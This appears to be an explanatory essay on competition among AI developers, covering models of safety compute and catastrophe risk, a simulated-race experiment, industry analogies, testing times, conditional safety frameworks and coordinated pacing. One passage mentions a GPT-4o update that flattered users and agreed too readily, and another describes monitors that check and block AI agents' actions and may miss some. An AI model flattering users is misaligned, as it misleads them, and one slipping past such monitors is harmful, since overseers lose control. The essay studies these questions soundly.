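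The danger in the model is that people lose control of AI. This risk builds up for as long as a developer has a dangerous AI system in use, and each time it trains a more capable one. Safety research lowers both kinds of risk. A year of it at the 5 percent share cuts the danger at every later stage by 64 percent. If developers slow down, they spend longer with each dangerous system, but they also know more about safety by the time they build it. Slowing down would add danger only if safety researchers learned nothing in the meantime.

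Developers that finish early are more likely to win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. If three developers finish at the same time, each has a 33 percent chance of winning it. If one finishes a year ahead of the other two, its chance rises to 55 percent. But a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

If all three developers wait an extra month, none falls behind, and each loses only 0.25 percent of its expected profit because the money arrives later. Waiting is worthwhile for them if it raises their chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least 0.25 percent in relative terms.

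If only one developer waits, it loses another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. It also removes only a third as much danger than if all three waited, since its rivals carry on. So it will wait only if a month's delay by all three would have raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 8.3 percent or more, which is 33 times the benefit that would persuade the group.

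Gan compares the race with the common rule that would give the three developers the highest joint profit:

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
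| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost stops capability research, but developers still finish in under six years because their compute grows nearly 3,000-fold in that time. If they can wait at most one extra year, perhaps because a foreign rival would otherwise catch up, even the best common rule leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

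Developers race this fast only when there is a prize for speed and the risk is shared. Without the prize, they would use only 0.33 percent of their compute for capability research. If the prize remained but each developer bore all the risk it created, they would use 3.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent.

If all developers published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so they would also slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies keep some findings private and publish others late, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

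### Developers can race away some of the benefit

A regulator might try to make the race safer by requiring more safety research without limiting speed. Gan tested this by raising the share every developer spent on safety research from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 53.6 percent. It was 4.1 percent when developers spent the same 25 percent under a common rule on speed.

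Part of the reason is that safety research has diminishing returns in the model. Half of what developers learn about safety doesn't depend on dedicated compute, so using five times as much compute speeds up learning by only 62 percent. The model's equations imply that the risk would have been about 46 percent if developers had kept capability research at 50 percent. But they had less reason to hold back once the risk was lower, so they raised capability research to 75 percent, which undid about a quarter of the improvement.

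Developers also race faster if safety research becomes more productive. When each month of safety research yields 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed. But the developers raise capability research to 61 percent of compute, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tried, developers lost 26 to 34 percent of the benefit by racing faster.

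This is a rebound effect like the one in energy use, but it is too small to cancel the original gain, so better safety research still makes the race safer. But audits like those in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, would not change how much developers stand to gain from speed.

A single developer that slows down reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three developers cuts capability research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to everyone. Most of the drop comes directly from the developer that slowed down, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had stayed at 50 percent.

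### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan describes these numbers as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would use 50 percent of their compute for capability research. Gan therefore assumes the 18-month race and derives the 69 months under a common rule from it.

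In a lower-risk case, Gan sets the chance of catastrophe in the race at 25 percent. The common rule then allows 0.72 percent of compute for capability research, which gives a takeoff period of about 48 months and lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. A racing developer needs about seven times as much benefit from a month's delay as the group does, compared with 33 times in the main case. Removing the prize for speed closes 69 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule, down from 91 percent.

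Many AI researchers would choose an even lower risk. Gan cites surveys with median answers of 5 to 10 percent, although those questions didn't assume a takeoff this fast. Below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce its starting point, because developers would use more than half their compute for capability research even without a prize.

The model also leaves out the revenue developers earn from customers along the way, so when 25 percent of compute goes to safety, its developers put the other 75 percent into capability research and serve no customers. A real company would need the revenue, so it probably couldn't speed up that much, and the safety requirement would then work better than Gan's figure suggests.

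### Who gives up the compute

A developer can take compute for safety from its customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these choices for a single developer with the same takeoff period and the same 75 percent risk. Initially, 50 percent of the compute goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. A regulator wants to reduce the risk without customers losing more than 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period.

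If the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share, that share can fall to 35.2 percent and safety's share can rise to 14.8 percent. The risk then falls to 57.7 percent, and better models arrive as quickly as before.

The developer can do better by giving most of the extra compute to safety early. In the best schedule that Gan found, safety starts with over a third of all compute and is back to 5 percent by the time AI is halfway to its final level of capability. The risk falls to 51 percent, and customers lose no more than before. Early safety research protects against every danger that comes later. Customers also lose less when the research is done early, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then.

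Taking compute from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models. It may also delay the chips they would get when the research ends. Still, this option sacrifices less than the alternative if research already uses a large enough share of the compute, because each chip then speeds up the research only a little. In Gan's calculation, that share is anything above about 64 percent.

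Capability research may take up more than 64 percent of Anthropic's compute bill, since paying customers account for so little of it. Gan puts the share not spent on paying customers at 73 percent or more in the first half of 2026, but that includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so capability research alone could be below 64 percent.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has agreed to slow down, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. The company could use the revenue from those customers to offset some of what it loses by slowing down.

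As in the basic contest, a modest transfer from capability research would only slightly weaken a developer's position. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50 to 40.7 percent of compute delays the end of the takeoff period by 1.2 months. Under the rules of the three-way race, a developer that finished 1.2 months after its rivals would win the prize about 31 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three finished together.

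### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published one figure that can be compared with these models. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). About 12 percent went to research and development that AI itself carried out.

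Safety got a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute, about 3.6 to 4.4 percent if research and development took between 60 and 73 percent. That is close to the 5 percent in Gan's models. If that week was typical, safety compute cost Anthropic roughly $350 million to $430 million in the third quarter.

The company's total effort on safety may be larger than this suggests. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A team could spend months designing a test for deception and then run it on a few chips. To see how much of Anthropic's effort goes to safety, we would also need to know how many people work on it and what they cost, and such figures are hard to find for any frontier developer.

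We also can't tell from one week's figure whether safety's share of compute falls when compute is tight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a measure for tracking AI development. In it, the company promises to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. The company expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

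In July 2023, OpenAI made a much larger promise, pledging 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the total grew. If OpenAI's compute has tripled each year, as its spending has, then a fifth of what it had in July 2023 was less than 1 percent of what it had three years later. So even if OpenAI kept the promise in full, safety's share of its compute could have become very small.

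In 2024, a group of researchers including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times the share Anthropic reported, though the group's figure covers money, which also pays for staff.

A smaller increase would probably be manageable. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research compute from 6 to 12 percent, its other researchers would lose about 6 percent of theirs. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, they would work about 3 percent more slowly.

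Scarcity alone is therefore a weak explanation for a low safety share. Anthropic's safety researchers may not have enough useful experiments to use twice the compute. Or the company may value the extra safety at less than that 3 percent, which wouldn't be surprising if most of the benefit goes to other people.

### When safety helps the product

Some safety work makes a product easier to sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe. In their equations, *θ* can be negative, meaning that better performance makes safety easier. If *θ* were −0.5 in the earlier example, quadrupling everyone's compute would raise the chance that neither developer causes a disaster from 64 to 84 percent.

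AI customers also have good reason to want certain kinds of safety. A company that lets an AI agent work on its software would pay more for one that never deletes the wrong files. It gains much less from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital, and less still from research on controlling systems that don't exist yet. Competition for customers therefore encourages developers to prevent accidents that hurt their customers, but gives them less reason to prevent harm to everyone else.

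Safety research can also help developers build more capable models. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both more helpful and less likely to give harmful advice. This lowers the safety tax, since some of the compute used for safety can also improve capabilities.

In one version of Gan's model, each unit of compute spent on safety also advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. If a developer moves 10 percent of its compute from capability research to safety, this effect reduces the slowdown in its research from about 11 percent to 8 percent. But dangerous capabilities also arrive sooner than they would if safety research did not advance capabilities.

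Some safeguards already seem to cause little disruption. Anthropic has a system that checks what its AI agents are about to do and can stop them. According to IT之家, it checked more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors look at what agents have already done. They mark about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, but pass only about 50 of these to people. If each took two hours to review, three full-time employees could do the work.

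These figures exclude the compute that the monitors use, and a monitor can also be cheap because it misses things. To measure how much protection Anthropic's spending buys, evaluators could have agents attempt forbidden actions and count how many the monitors miss.

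## Whether pressure leads to corner-cutting

A developer can cut corners on safety without moving any compute. It can test a new model for a week instead of a month, or release it before anyone has finished the report on its risks. It might do this because it can't pay for careful work, or because it can pay but fears that a rival will release first. More money would help in the first case but do little in the second.

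### An experiment with a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to compete in a simple version of such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them. Their main analysis covers 338 people. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe move advanced the company 1 step, and an unsafe move advanced it 1.5 steps.

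Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. If both players moved safely, each earned 1 point, and if both moved unsafely, each earned 2. If only one moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

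The winner could still lose all the points from the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

In a nine-round game, a player's expected earnings would be:

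| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always safe, rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risks, the players do far better if both stay safe. But one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who makes none, and it adds little to the risk, even when the maximum is 90 percent.

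The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Suppose the prize is large and close, and unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast but lose everything with probability *p*. Teams are better off all being safe when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, when *p* is above 33 percent. But in the model, unsafe development spreads whenever *p* is below about 78 percent, because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one. Teams therefore race at a risk of 60 percent, even though they would be better off all being safe, and stop only when the risk is higher, such as 90 percent.

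### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they played unsafe.

Both predictions failed. Participants made unsafe moves about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their moves. The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time. So people responded somewhat to risk, but much less than the model predicted.

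The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had. They estimate that if a participant who had just played safe had a 50 percent chance of switching to unsafe after a safe move by the rival, that chance would rise to about 65 percent after an unsafe one.

They also report that people who were behind were more likely to play unsafe, which gave the paper its title, but the evidence for this is much weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that averaged over all these situations, players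 who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

The rules may also have encouraged unsafe play by people who were behind, because only winners could suffer a setback. For example, a player who is unsafe in eight of the nine rounds, against a rival who is unsafe in all nine, loses the race but is sure to keep 16.6 points. A player who expects to lose can therefore play unsafely without risking a setback. An AI developer that is behind can still suffer one, and its model might also harm other people.

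### How much weight exploratory results can bear

Researchers who search their data for patterns after their predictions fail have many chances to find one by luck. A result this strong (*p* = 0.048) would turn up about one time in 20 even if being behind made no difference, and the researchers could have reported other patterns instead. The result is best treated as an idea to test in the next experiment.

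In the main analysis, the response to a rival's unsafe move is unlikely to be due to luck (*p* = 0.001). But the response is smaller in the preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play throughout. In that analysis, the same participant's chance of making an unsafe move would rise from 50 to only about 57 percent, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore be a difference between pairs. A follow-up could settle this by pairing people with a computer that makes safe and unsafe moves at random.

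Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The participants were members of the public playing for a few pounds, with no colleagues, regulators or reputations to worry about. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that one company's carelessness can spread to another, and hardly any to the idea that falling behind makes a company careless.

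### When companies lack money

Other industries have much longer records. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profits and accidents of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. It used each airline's profit margin from the year before, so the cost of an accident couldn't have lowered that profit.

When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. For a typical airline of the 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so good managers making some airlines both safer and more profitable don't fully explain it.

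The main weakness is that accidents are rare. The average airline had 1.3 a year, most of them not fatal, so the estimates are imprecise. The link also seemed to hold mostly among smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect at the largest, possibly because regulators watched them more closely.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goal, according to BYU, the university that announced the results. Each 10 percent difference from the goal, in either direction, went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Perhaps managers close to their goal are tempted to save a little on maintenance to reach it, while those with no hope of reaching it have less reason to. If so, the airlines in the worst financial trouble weren't taking the most risk.

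Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied far more accidents in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. They matched official US workplace injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6 percent higher.

Debt might not be the cause, since a badly run company could have both more debt and more injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a temporary tax cut on profits brought home from abroad in 2004, the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. They compared the affected companies with similar ones that were mostly unaffected. Companies that gained cash tended to have fewer injuries afterwards, and companies that lost it had more. On average, one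 standard deviation of extra cash flow would cut injuries by about 8 to 12 percent.

The weakness of this method is that the affected companies may have differed from the others in some way that nobody measured, although it would be quite a coincidence if such a difference produced the same result three times. However, in Cohn and Wardlaw's data from ordinary years, the link between cash and injuries disappeared once they compared each workplace with itself over time. A small earlier study also found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations, but it didn't count injuries.

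Pressure from lenders can have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans and their creditors pushed them to cut costs.

These studies suggest that companies short of cash spend moderately less on safety. The findings apply better to small AI developers than to leaders like Anthropic, whose accounts show that it could easily pay for more testing.

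### When work is too valuable to stop

A company can also become less careful when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, the mines became richer, but they also had more injuries and broke more safety rules. When a mine gained cash without its metal becoming more valuable, injuries fell.

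High prices give a mine money to spend on safety, but they also increase the income it loses whenever it stops work for a safety check. Charles and colleagues found that the second effect was larger.

AI developers in 2026 were much like mines in a boom. Their revenue was growing very fast, and for the same reason each chip and each week became more valuable. So a developer could cut its testing even as it grew richer. This describes the leading companies better than the idea that they couldn't afford safety.

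### Rushed science

Scientists have to worry about being beaten to a discovery, because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes it first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this to study rivalry among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

Structural biologists deposit their results in a public database, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could therefore measure the quality of the work separately from its importance. They estimated each protein's importance from what scientists knew before starting work on it, such as the number of earlier papers about it.

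Proteins ranked near the top for importance were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Scientists finished the structures of the top-ranked proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible, and who cared much less about publishing first. Quality fell with importance in these groups too, but less steeply. After subtracting that decline, Hill and Stein attribute the remaining difference of 0.4 standard deviations to competition. In a separate survey, they randomly varied how competitive a project sounded, and scientists said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on the more competitive ones.

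Hill and Stein's most direct measure doesn't support their conclusion, though. Structures that two teams had actually raced to finish were completed about five months sooner than others, but their quality wasn't significantly lower. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the races they fear, which may not be the ones that happen. That is plausible, but their conclusion then depends on the indirect comparison.

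The publicly funded groups also worked faster than everyone else, partly because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and their structures were better on average. Fast work isn't always careless, so we can't judge an AI developer's testing only by how many days it takes.

Other scientists later redid many of the rushed structures, and most of the lost quality eventually came back. This cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion over about fifty years. A developer can sometimes repair a rushed release too, by withdrawing the model or adding a filter, but not if it has published the model's weights, because it can't recall the copies.

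### When customers want leniency

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied private garages that test car emissions in New York State. The state sets the price of the test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year.

The researchers analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010. For each extra rival within about two city blocks, a garage's pass rate rose by roughly 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on what they adjusted for. Since about 7 percent of cars failed, each extra rival led a garage to pass between one and two of every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when other garages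 were nearby. New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates and did not observe it directly. They adjusted for each car's age, model and mileage, but some other difference between neighbourhoods could still explain the result. The comparison with garages that had no customers to lose makes this less likely.

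The effect of one more rival was also small compared with how much garages seem to cheat anyway. Earlier studies of an older type of test estimated that garages passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Most of the leniency didn't depend on having a competitor nearby. But a garage with no rival on its street still has rivals across town, so we can't conclude that a true monopolist would cheat this much.

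AI customers can also prefer a less careful product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because users in its trials liked it.

### Testing times and safety reports

The best-known evidence about AI developers concerns testing time. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o in one week. The Financial Times reported that by April 2025 some testers had only days to examine new models, which its sources blamed on competition.

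OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But some problems take people a long time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. If that is typical, a week would be too short even with automation, unless someone already knew what to look for.

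Developers have also published their test results late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish a report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model wasn't at the frontier.

A late report prevents outsiders from checking the testing during the weeks when a new model earns the most, though it doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor. By the earlier estimate, a frontier model on one marketplace loses half its share of revenue in about twelve weeks, so six weeks is a substantial part of its commercial life.

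These cases happened when publishing a report was voluntary. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model. That removes most of the advantage of releasing first and reporting later, because rivals have to follow the same rule. The law doesn't set a minimum testing period, so a company under pressure could still publish its report on time after only a week of testing.

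### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The leading developers also publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will use. Several of these frameworks now mention competitors.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce the adjustment publicly, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company's own use of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

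Anthropic made the largest change. In 2023 it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. An October 2024 version of the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the industry should do. According to *Time*, the company would try to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead.

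All of these clauses concern what other developers do, and none lets a company relax its safeguards because it is short of money or chips. They are therefore the most direct evidence that leading developers expect rivalry, more than a shortage of resources, to weaken their safeguards. They don't show that this has happened, since a company can reserve the right to relax its safeguards and never use it.

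There is also a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a rival has already released a model that can help someone make a weapon, a second company protects people much less by withholding a similar one. Its safeguards would burden it as much as before but prevent less harm.

Several of these clauses might cause trouble in combination. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled players who copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Two copiers who both start safe stay safe as long as neither makes a mistake, so a conditional promise can support caution. But if one plays unsafe by accident, the other copies it, and they then take turns playing unsafe. Among AI developers, one company with no framework could release a dangerous model and so give all the others permission to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit how far it relaxed its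 own safeguards, but it could still relax them.

### Other explanations

A company may cut corners because its leaders care more about other things than safety. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as joint head of the OpenAI team that was meant to receive the 20 percent of compute mentioned earlier. He said safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI was short of compute, but someone also had to decide which team would go without. Competition may have influenced that decision, but so may the wish to sell more, which a monopolist would also have.

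Companies may also take a risk without knowing it. OpenAI said it hadn't been testing specifically for flattery before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. More time would have helped only if testers had used it to look for new problems.

A third possible reason for cutting corners is that companies wouldn't pay for most of the harm they might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls firms *judgment-proof* when they have too few assets to cover the damage. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that removed this risk would be worth $10 billion to society. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so the precaution is worth at most $1 billion to its owners. They would refuse to spend $2 billion on it, even if the company had no competitors.

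Trout says overconfident founders and a race for market share may also lead AI developers to take too little care, and proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and could gain from such a rule, but the argument about limited assets is standard in economics.

Several well-funded companies have cut corners in ways that scarcity can't easily explain. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing worn equipment. BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world at the time. Volkswagen, one of the largest carmakers, fitted cars with devices that detected emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly only during the tests. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies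 Cheat* describes mathematical models in which fiercer competition leads to more cheating of this kind. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, although it had ample money.

Companies under pressure have sometimes been careful, too. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, even though Chinese developers were releasing strong open-weight models, and released it less than a month later. OpenAI had a particular reason to be careful, because it couldn't take the weights back after releasing them. It also earned its money from other models, so the delay cost it little.

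In the spring of 2026, Anthropic showed what looks like a costlier kind of restraint when it limited outsiders' use of its Mythos model to cybersecurity. It was competing closely with OpenAI and could have sold wider access. But it was so short of compute that it was rationing its existing customers, and it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone. The shortage may therefore have reduced the revenue it gave up by being cautious.

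To separate rivalry from these other causes, researchers would need to know when each developer began and finished testing each model. If testing shortened mainly in the weeks before a rival's expected release, rivalry would be the likely reason. If it shortened steadily regardless of what rivals were doing, automation or the leaders' own priorities would explain it better. Developers already have these dates and could publish them without revealing anything about how their models work.

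## Whether developers can slow down together

A developer that cuts testing short because a rival is about to release might test for longer if the rival agreed to wait too. People in the industry call it *pacing* when developers deliberately advance capabilities more slowly than they could. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, which stops progress altogether, and complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

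A shortage of money and chips makes it harder for a developer to slow down alone, but may make it easier for all developers to slow down together.

### What a pause would cost

Suppose Anthropic had stopped improving its models in the autumn of 2026 while its competitors kept improving theirs. Its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, and it owed $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, mostly for compute. Under the formula Zhang and colleagues fitted to OpenRouter's sales, it would have kept about 13 percent of its market share after a year. Even if the market had tripled, Anthropic's revenue would have fallen to about $26 billion a year.

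If every developer of closed models had stopped at once, Anthropic would have lost customers only to open-weight models and other alternatives. It would have kept about 34 percent of its share, and if the market had still tripled, its revenue would have stayed about the same. These numbers are rough, because Anthropic's large customers switch more slowly than OpenRouter's, and the market would probably grow less if nobody released better models. Even so, a company with Anthropic's debts could perhaps survive a shared pause, though it probably couldn't survive a long pause alone.

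A developer that slowed down alone could try to pay its bills by renting out the chips it no longer needed for research. It would easily find customers during a shortage, but the most likely ones would be its rivals, who would use the chips to get further ahead. Its share price would probably fall too, which would make it easier for rivals to hire away staff who are paid partly in shares.

A limit on every developer would avoid most of these problems. As in the two-firm contest, each would make more profit than if they all reinvested their savings. They would also have more chips for the customers whose access they now ration.

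Scarcity makes an agreed limit on AI development easier to enforce. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they need large clusters of chips in buildings with enormous power connections. An inspector could find most of these buildings. If chips were cheap and plentiful, many more companies could train a powerful model without anyone noticing.

### When two rivals will hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two developers that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each developer can work at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while safety research and institutions advance at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable developer gets ahead of safety. After that, a disaster could happen at any time, and it would end both developers' profits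 for good.

A developer's profit is proportional to *e* to the power *αA* − *βB*, where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both developers earn more when both advance.

For example, let *α* be 0.3, *β* be 0.2 and *g* be 0.5. A year of work at full speed raises a developer's own profit by about 35 percent and lowers its rival's by about 18 percent. If both race, each one's profit grows at a rate of 10 percent a year. If both work at half speed, so that their work never outpaces safety, each one's profit grows at 5 percent a year.

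Suppose also that investors discount future profits at 20 percent a year, and that racing brings a constant risk of disaster, *λ*. Starting from the point where capability and safety are level, racing is worth 1/(0.20 − 0.10 + *λ*) billion dollars to a developer that earns $1 billion a year. Pacing is worth 1/(0.20 − 0.05), or about $6.7 billion.

| Risk of disaster while racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What the developers do |
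|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $7.7 billion | $6.7 billion | Race |
| 10% a year | $5.0 billion | $6.7 billion | Race or pace |
| 20% a year | $3.3 billion | $6.7 billion | Pace |

Pacing lowers each developer's growth by 5 percentage points a year, so it is worthwhile only if it removes a risk of more than 5 percent a year. When the risk is smaller, a promise to pace forever wouldn't hold, because either developer could earn more by racing, whatever the other did.

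If a leader's rival is sure to keep racing, the leader gives up 15 percentage points of growth by slowing to half speed, because the rival's progress continues to reduce the leader's profit. So the leader will slow down alone only if the risk is above 15 percent a year.

Between 5 and 15 percent, both developers would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader ends up only 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced all along, but that loss is enough to deter it from slowing down.

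With a constant risk, the two dividing lines are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. They are far apart when competition is highly positional, as it seems to be in AI. If *α* is 3 and *β* is 2.9, profits still grow at 10 percent a year when both developers race, but a developer that stands still while its rival races now loses about 94 percent of its profit in a year. That is close to the share of revenue that a frontier version loses on OpenRouter. Pacing together is still worthwhile at any risk above 5 percent a year, but a leader would now slow down alone only if the chance of disaster within a year were at least 78 percent. An agreement therefore matters most when competition is highly positional, because developers then have the least reason to slow down alone.

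### Faster safety research and hidden progress

When safety research progresses faster, developers give up less speed by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first example, developers that keep level with safety give up a fifth of their speed instead of half. The dividing lines fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers race faster when safety research improves. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can avoid the risk completely by staying level with safety, so better safety research lets them cooperate at a faster speed.

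Developers also have to start slowing down early enough. If capability is already ahead of safety, they must pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a 10 percent risk in the first example, two equally advanced developers would wait up to about 2.3 years. If capability were ahead of safety by more than about 14 months of full-speed work, they would race instead.

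Slowing down together is harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress. Companies often use a model internally before they release it, so a developer could speed up without its rivals knowing. By the time they found out and sped up too, it would have a lead they couldn't close.

How much secrecy an agreement can survive depends on how positional the competition is. With a 10 percent risk and the first set of numbers, developers would keep pacing as long as they learned of each other's progress within about four years. With an *α* of 3 and a *β* of 2.9, they would have to learn of it within about ten weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten or eliminate this delay.

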